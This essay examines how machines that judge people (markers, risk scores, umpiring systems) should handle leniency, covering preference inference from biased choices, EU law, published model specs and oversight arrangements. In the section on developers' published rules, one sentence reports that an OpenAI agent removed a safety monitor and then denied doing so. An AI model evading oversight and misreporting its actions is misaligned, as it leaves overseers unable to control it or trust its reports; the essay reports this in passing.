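Improving an umpire's eyesight is an experiment. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that in some cases only an experiment will do. They consider a person who chooses repeatedly among options that succeed or fail, and an observer who sees only the choices. The person may misperceive results, noticing a fraction u of the successes and mistaking a fraction v of the failures for successes. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it appears to him to succeed with probability:

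uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, a diner might enjoy 40% of his meals at a restaurant but remember half of the bad ones as good. He would then behave exactly like an unbiased diner who enjoys 70% of his meals there (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). An app that recommends restaurants could follow both men for years and do no better than chance at identifying the biased one.

An app could try to find out whether a diner is biased by arranging a series of bad meals. A diner who reinterprets bad meals as good because he already believes in the restaurant will keep going back, while an unbiased diner will stop. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures the test needs. But the test works only for a bias that depends on what the person already believes. A diner who recognises every bad meal but forgets some of the good ones would respond to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased diner would, so the test would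 not detect his bias.

The test also requires someone to supply misleading cases on purpose. Researchers could give an umpire misleading pitches in a practice cage, but nobody should give a parole board false files about real prisoners.

### Modelling the errors people are known to make

The missing assumption can come from psychology. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models errors that have a known form, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Their method finds which combinations of values and errors best explain what a person did.

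A well-understood error can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can reach either of two rewards only by passing a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, so his behaviour doesn't show which he would prefer. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the one he likes better.

Attributing the wrong error to a person can be worse than assuming they made none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, works through the last few nights and still misses the deadline because he underestimated how long it would take. A system that recognized only short-term thinking as an error might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he could do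 it again.

A recent method uses a language model to look for the errors. The usual formula for learning from comparisons is:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures how reliable the person's choice is. If A is better by two units, someone with a β of 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and someone with a β of 0.1 only 55% of the time, so the second person's choice is weak evidence of which is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each choice its own β, which is lower when a language model flags the choice as reflecting a known cognitive bias.

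They tested this on questions designed to provoke such biases, using training data in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. The untrained model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training in the usual way reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. The method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the detector recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but made almost no difference for the four where the detector's accuracy was close to chance.

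These results depend on questions with a known right answer. Horter and colleagues used some of those answers to set the method's strength and to correct the detector where it pointed the wrong way. It is a mistake to think that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, whatever anyone values, but the designer is still trying to find out whether it is a mistake to give a man three days off his sentence on his birthday. A detector that flagged the birthday leniency as an error would reflect someone's opinion about mercy. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational.

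### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid needing a list of errors by training a neural network to learn how people plan. They simulated agents moving around a grid with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Some also chose partly at random.

The researchers needed two assumptions. The first was that the agents planned in the same way on similar grids. The second was either that the agents' goals were known for some grids, so the network could train on those first, or that the agents were nearly competent, which gave the network a starting point. The researchers scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the values the method inferred.

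| Method | Share of the possible reward, averaged over all agents |
| --- | --- |
| Learn the errors, with values known on some grids | 89.5% |
| Learn the errors, starting from near-competence | 86.4% |
| Assume that agents are right most of the time | 79.7% |
| Assume that agents are always right | 67.0% |
| Learn the errors with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row seems to show the theorem holding in practice. Without an assumption that the agents were trying to do something sensible, the network learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

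Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the result because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the agents planned perfectly, an exact mathematical planner scored 98%, against about 87% for the networks. The researchers conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the agents' errors. Their detailed results are more favorable to the method, since the exact planner averaged only 72% over all the agents and did very badly with some that chose partly at random. But the agents were simulated, and real people may make different errors in different tasks.

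For umpires, the "grids with known values" could be practice sessions in which the league pays only for accuracy. A system could learn from these sessions how umpires misjudge pitches, and then attribute any further leniency in real games to something they value. That inference would be wrong if the crowd at a real game changes how well umpires see.

### Asking people, and starting from the role

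Researchers can also ask people which of their judgments they stand by. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model discussed examples with 21 people who were judging whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. The model guessed what each person was looking for and suggested other things to consider. Afterwards it predicted their judgments with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without this discussion. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79% in the second study.

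Some participants changed their idea of respect after reading the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as refinement, and it may have been. But a different suggestion might have refined their idea differently, and their later judgments would then have agreed with that suggestion.

Armstrong and Mindermann expected this difficulty. They cite experiments in which people reversed their opinion of what was rational after hearing an argument, and others in which the order of the questions changed the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as support from the standpoint a person ends up with, and acknowledges that someone must specify how to elicit it. What people say may also be a poor guide to what they do. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's stated priorities matched the qualities they saw in the chatbot answers they rewarded,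 but were almost unrelated to the text features meant to measure those qualities.

Asking people about a pattern in their judgments seems more useful if they see the pattern first. An umpire who has never noticed that his strike zone shrinks on 0-2 counts can't say why it does. If the league shows him the data, he can at least say whether he wants to keep doing it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake, instead of the preferences of particular people. This removes much of the need to infer the motives behind people's judgments. If the umpire's job is to say where the ball went, then calls swayed by kindness or timidity are errors, however sincere the umpire is. The accurate umpire's adjustment is a good way to do that job with poor eyesight, but a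 machine that tracks the ball better doesn't need it.

The role in effect provides the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. This works best where people agree on what the role requires. Teaching is a harder case because teachers are supposed both to certify what pupils know and to help them do well, and a teacher who raises a 64 to a 65 is choosing between the two.

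### Four practical tests

A designer who can't read judges' minds can still learn something by changing their situation and seeing whether the leniency survives.

One way to start telling a value from an error is to give the people judging better information. If they become less lenient, their leniency was probably a way of coping with doubt, and only a system whose judgments remain uncertain, such as one that marks essays, may still need it. But information that reduces doubt usually reveals other things too. A teacher who sees a pupil's classwork learns more about her ability, but also that she is polite and tries hard. If his marks change, either could be the reason.

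Disclosure tests whether judges will defend what they do. New York's teachers largely stopped rounding up within months of a newspaper report, which suggests that many of them didn't think they could justify it in public. But they were also under orders from the state, and a teacher may give up a kindness she still believes in to keep her job. A popular prejudice can also pass the test, because a judge who shares it can announce it proudly. And the test doesn't work for leniency that judges don't know about, like that of the federal judges who never mentioned the general's character.

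A change in the judge's incentives can reveal leniency that serves the judge, as the introduction of reviews did in tennis. Bonuses for schools didn't make New York's teachers round up more, so self-interest is a less likely motive there. But leniency that persists when incentives change may still be an error. Someone who believes that a run of strikes makes a ball more likely will keep believing it whatever they are paid. A judge may also abandon a sincere value if the incentive is strong enough.

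The last test is whether the people affected, including those who lose by the leniency, accept it once they understand it. They should answer before they know whether they will gain or lose. Passengers might agree that an inspector should let off someone who boarded to help a stranger, but not agree to stricter treatment on football nights, when any of them could be the honest passenger with a dead phone.

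People can also approve of each instance of leniency but dislike the combined result. Each of the seven students with B's would have accepted an A, although an A would have been worth less to each of them if all seven had one. A majority may also accept a rule whose burden falls entirely on a few people, so a designer needs to know who objected as well as how many.

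## Who decides how lenient a machine should be

A designer may know which leniency is worth keeping but lack the authority to keep it. When a ticket inspector lets off a passenger whose phone has died, her decision affects one person, few people hear about it, and a colleague may fine the next passenger with the same problem. If the railway replaces its inspectors with a machine, somebody has to choose a threshold for every passenger on every train, even if they only keep the supplier's default.

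People are lenient inconsistently. When New York's teachers marked exams, two pupils who scored 64 could get different results. A machine given only the score will raise every 64 or none, unless its designers make it choose at random. Raising all or none treats pupils more equally than the teachers did, but someone now has to defend that policy.

Human leniency is also easy to deny. An umpire who withholds strike three can say that the pitch looked outside. A machine's leniency setting leaves a record, but the record helps the people affected by the setting only if they can see it. Eric Loomis argued before Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016 that he couldn't challenge the risk score his judge had consulted, because the company that made the scoring software, COMPAS, kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores, as long as the scores came with warnings and didn't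 determine the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the company provides only limited documentation of how COMPAS works.

Finally, an appeal court can correct one judge's ruling without changing anyone else's. A badly chosen setting in a machine repeats the same mistake in every similar case, but changing it once can correct them all. England's authorities, for example, replaced a whole summer's grades within days.

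Setting one standard for many cases is not entirely new. Legislators have long fixed maximum penalties and exam boards have fixed pass marks, but officials could soften those rules in particular cases. With a machine, whoever controls the setting also decides when to soften the rule.

### The candidates

Legislatures, leagues and exam boards can change a rule openly, and people know whom to blame for the change. But they seldom put a number on phrases such as "beyond reasonable doubt", and they may prefer not to. A legislator can vote for a harsh penalty to look tough while relying on officials to apply it gently. Setting a numerical threshold would force her to choose between looking tough and allowing leniency.

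Judges and teachers know far more about the cases than designers do. But if designers copy a profession's practice, they also copy habits its members wouldn't defend, and they impose the majority's habits on members who disagree. Once the machine does most of the work, the profession may also lose the skill that made its practice worth copying.

The people judged know best how a wrong decision harms them. They are good judges of leniency when each expects it to help them at some times and hurt them at others. Every baseball team has batters and pitchers, so a larger strike zone both helps and hurts it. It was therefore reasonable to give players seats on the committee that approved the challenge system. Burglars and householders rarely switch sides like this. Students are in between, because each would like a generous mark but competes with others who would get one too.

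The wider public has a claim to a say in the decision because it pays for courts and relies on diplomas. But people asked about leniency in general may not think of the rare cases in which it matters. Their answers can also depend on the options offered, as baseball's surveys of fans and players suggest.

An institution that uses a machine, such as a school or a railway, knows local conditions and can be held accountable for the results. But its costs may differ from everyone else's. In the earlier example, a wrongful fine cost the railway £60 and a missed one £20, so the threshold was 0.75. Suppose only one wrongly fined passenger in four complains, and the others cost the railway nothing. The average wrongful fine then costs it £15, and its threshold falls to 15/(15 + 20), or 0.43. The railway would save money by fining some people who had probably paid, even before counting the fines it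 keeps.

The company that trains a model often decides by default how lenient the model is, because few customers will change a setting they don't know about. The company is also the party furthest from the individual case. It may sell the same model to a court in one country and a school in another, and it answers to those customers rather than to defendants or pupils.

No candidate is good at every part of the job, so a sensible arrangement would divide it. The rule-making body would decide how bad each kind of error is, professionals would propose exceptions, and the institution would run the system. The people judged need a way to challenge the result, and the company that trains the machine should have as little say as possible.

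### European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, and it covers the cases in this report unevenly.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Marking students' work | High-risk, as a system that evaluates learning outcomes |
| Helping a court to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | High-risk |
| Helping law enforcement authorities to assess the risk of reoffending | High-risk, and banned in some forms when based solely on profiling |
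| Checking afterwards whether a teacher departed from her usual marking pattern | Usually exempt, if it doesn't replace or influence her marks without proper human review |
| Calling balls and strikes | Not on the high-risk list |

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that a person can oversee them and disregard their output. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

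The exemption for software that checks teachers' marking matters because such software could discourage leniency even if it marks no scripts itself. If a teacher gave extra marks to a pupil with flu, the software would flag them as an anomaly, and if her school questioned every anomaly, she might stop giving them. However, the exemption does not apply if the software profiles people. The EU's definition of profiling includes evaluating someone's performance at work, so a teacher could argue that the full duties apply.

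Europe's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated means, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person affected has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

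The word "solely" limits this protection. According to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, Ofqual maintained in 2020 that its model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Yet the model ignored teachers' predictions in large classes. The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

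These laws give people several ways to question a machine's decision, but none specifies how lenient the machine should be. A system could comply whether it rounds up every near miss or none.

### What developers have published

Most schools and courts that use a language model will not have trained it, so its developer's rules affect how it judges. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world now publish documents describing how their models should behave, but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

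In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, of which faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Each rule has one of five levels of authority, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Nobody in a conversation can override a rule at the top level. Context alone can set aside a rule at the bottom level, where OpenAI wants to keep as many rules as possible.

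A school that tells the model to be generous with borderline scripts should therefore usually get a generous marker. OpenAI has in effect left most choices about leniency to its customers, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair argument against OpenAI making the choice, but it doesn't show that the customer should make it when the consequences fall on a pupil who has no say in the instructions.

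The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) placed one relevant limit on customers, a fairness rule at the top level. Under this rule, the model should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar situations. In the Spec's example, the model breaks the rule if it gives Mike 5 out of 5 for a proof of Pythagoras's theorem and Maria 4.5 for the same proof. The example is easy because a name has nothing to do with a proof. People usually disagree about whether a circumstance, such as a pupil's flu, is relevant, and the example would not help a model decide that.

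The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals more directly with instructions that fit a case badly. In one example, a user who once asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether she means to make an exception or would like to wait, and should neither place the order straight away nor flatly refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the reasoning for this. A model that reads instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, but one that decides privately what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

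This is close to Aristotle's account of equity, except that the model can ask the person who made the rule. A marker built on the same principle would report a sick pupil's 64 and ask the school whether the illness should count, rather than quietly raising the mark or failing him. This works well if someone at the school has time to answer. The new version also includes an instruction to follow the social and professional norms of the setting, which could lead the model to copy lenient customs that no one has examined.

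Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new examples because many have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic describes that document as the final authority on its vision for its Claude models, and generally prefers cultivating judgment to laying down strict rules. A model with good judgment should cope better with a case like the woman who boarded a train to help a stranger, but a defendant could not predict what it would do. Anthropic also says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, so a court would need to find out whether its own model did.

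Published rules also show only how a company intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. A school would learn more by having the model mark the school's own borderline scripts twice, once with a mention of illness and once without.

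### Asking the public

Developers have tried asking the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained a small model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and did equally well at language and mathematics.

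OpenAI has asked for feedback on specific model behaviour. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports a pilot study with over 1,000 users around the time of the Model Spec's February 2025 version. Later that year, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to contentious questions, compared their rankings with the Spec and changed some of its wording. With the October 2026 version, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

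These exercises can reveal that a company has overlooked something. They are less useful for setting leniency, because nearly everyone will vote for a principle such as "be fair", which doesn't determine how many guilty passengers should escape a fine to spare an innocent one. A panel could decide that number if it saw the results of several thresholds, including who would be wrongly fined under each. The company also decides which suggestions to adopt, so it is consulting participants rather than giving them power over the decision.

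### Publishing the threshold

The simplest way to control a machine's leniency is to publish the threshold and require everyone to use it. This helps people who would otherwise depend on a sympathetic official, and anyone who wants to argue that the threshold is wrong.

A published threshold means little unless the machine's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the railway announces that it fines people only when the machine gives at least a 75% probability that they haven't paid. If only 60 in 100 passengers with that score haven't paid, the true threshold is 60%. The railway claims to treat a wrongful fine as three times as bad as a missed one, but it is acting as if the fine were only 1.5 times as bad. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of risk scores in criminal justice report how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. The probabilities can also become less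 accurate as people's behaviour changes. Outsiders would have to check the scores regularly against what happened, and the threshold should lapse if nobody does.

A single threshold also doesn't protect everyone equally. The ticket inspector used the same threshold every day, but fined some honest passengers on match nights and none on weekdays. More generally, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when base rates differ between groups, a score normally cannot both mean the same thing for each group and produce the same error rates in each. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and should publish that decision too.

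### A human who can overrule the machine

Letting an official depart from the machine's result helps people whose circumstances are missing from the machine's data, when the official uses the extra information well. In a study of 62 American bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

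People who overrule a machine can also bring back the favouritism it was supposed to remove. In Virginia, judges often departed from a risk score at sentencing. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with lighter sentences than the score recommended, and being Black was associated with longer ones.

This arrangement can fail in two ways. Officials may approve whatever the machine produces, so that their approval is a formality but they still take the blame. Or they may start to ignore it, and the score in Virginia did lose influence over time. The court studies so far show little sign of automatic approval, though it is the more obvious fear. To guard against both problems, a court could require a short reason for each departure, publish how often each judge departs and in whose favour, and compare the results. Judges who never depart should have to explain that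 pattern, just as judges who always depart should.

Institutions may be tempted to give officials control over a machine's leniency only for show. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and that the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. An official might therefore be satisfied with a control that has almost no effect.

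### An appeal that the affected person can start

An appeal lets people challenge a mistake themselves instead of hoping an official notices it, but it mostly benefits those who know how to complain. If a marking system wrongly fails 100 pupils, half of them from families used to dealing with schools, those families are likely to gain most even if every appeal succeeds, because they are more likely to appeal.

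| | Families used to dealing with schools | Other families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly failed | 50 | 50 |
| Appealed and passed | 30 | 10 |
| Still wrongly failed | 20 | 40 |

The machine treated the two groups equally, but after the appeals one group is left with twice as many mistakes as the other. A school can reduce the gap by having someone review every mark close to the pass mark, without waiting for an appeal. When an appeal succeeds, the school should also check whether the same fault affected pupils who didn't appeal.

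Appeals become less effective when they are expensive or slow, or when the reviewer just runs the same model again. They also tend to make a system more lenient, because pupils have little reason to appeal against a mark that is too high. England's criminal courts partly address this problem by letting anyone ask the government's law officers to refer certain sentences to the Court of Appeal as unduly lenient. A similar power over marks would be hard to justify, since a pupil who had been told they passed could lose that pass because a stranger challenged it.

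### Leniency as a separate power

The last option is to have the machine apply the rule strictly and let a person excuse someone afterwards, as a governor does when pardoning a burglar. Unlike an umpire who calls a strike a ball out of kindness, the governor doesn't falsify the record. The finding of burglary stands, and the mercy is visible.

British exam boards already separate marking from leniency to a limited extent. An examiner marks the script without allowing for the pupil's troubles, and the school can then apply for "special consideration". The board may add up to 5% of the available marks for something as serious as a recent death in the family, and about 1% for a minor problem such as noise in the exam room. Narrowly missing a grade does not qualify a pupil for extra marks. The system is closer to a rule than to mercy, but it would work equally well if a machine marked the scripts.

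Alexander Hamilton defended the pardon in 1788, arguing that criminal law is necessarily severe and would be too cruel without easy access to exceptions. He wanted one person to hold the power because he thought a person with sole responsibility would take more care. Presidents' use of the power has not always supported his argument. Bill Clinton pardoned his half-brother, Donald Trump pardoned his son-in-law's father, and Joe Biden pardoned his son.

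Officials can also stop granting pardons, because they get little credit for mercy and a lot of blame if the person reoffends. Pardons are more likely to stay in use if anyone can apply and a board screens the applications, publishes its reasons and reports how many people it helps. Legislators might still leave a rule too harsh because they expect pardons to soften it. If the same exception keeps recurring, they should write it into the rule.

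### Whether people accept strict machines

People generally prefer human judges, but how strongly depends on the procedure and the case. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia reported in 2022 that Americans rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before a machine. The gap shrank when the machine held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. The gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the decision to be than with warmth or other human qualities. In experiments by Yalcin and colleagues, people accepted that an algorithm would be cheaper and quicker but trusted it less than a human judge, especially in emotionally complicated cases.

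These experiments described imaginary cases, and people may feel differently when they are the defendant. The experiments also compared humans with machines rather than leniency with strictness. Someone who rejects a robot judge may object to the robot or assume it will be harsh. To separate these reasons, researchers could describe a strict human, a lenient human, a strict machine and a lenient machine, and ask different people about each. If people rated the lenient machine well, much of the opposition to machine judges would be opposition to strictness.

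Acceptance also shouldn't decide the question alone. People liked England's replacement grades in 2020 partly because almost nobody lost by them at the time.

### Keeping practice open to change

Law often changes because a few judges depart from what the others do and their view spreads. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, warned in 2019 that combining human judges with AI could stop this process, a risk she called technological-legal lock-in. A system trained on past rulings favours what judges used to do, and if judges follow its advice, their rulings become the next set of training data.

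Suppose 10% of judges start giving lighter sentences to defendants who care for a disabled relative. A model that recommends the most common sentence will ignore the new practice. If judges follow the model in 70% of cases, as they did in the first randomised trial of a risk score, and the 10% follow it as often as the others, only 3% of these defendants will get the lighter sentence. When the developers retrain the model, the new practice will look more like an error. This effect works against any change that begins with a minority of judges, though it should be weaker than in this example because judges who feel strongly would probably depart from the model more often.

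Machines can also change too quickly. The October 2026 Model Spec was the eighth version since May 2024, and a developer can replace a model far more often than a legislature rewrites a law. Two pupils who write equally good essays a month apart could get different marks because a company in another country updated its software. An exam board should use one version of a model for a whole exam and test any replacement on old scripts first.

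Solving Crootof's problem requires a continuing supply of human judgments that the machine has not influenced. A court could have judges decide a small random sample of cases without seeing the machine's advice, and compare the results each year. If judges had become more lenient towards carers, the comparison would show it, and the court could ask the legislature whether to make the machine more lenient too. The drawback is that defendants in the sample would be judged differently from everyone else. The court could limit this by offering a review to any who were treated more harshly than the machine recommended.
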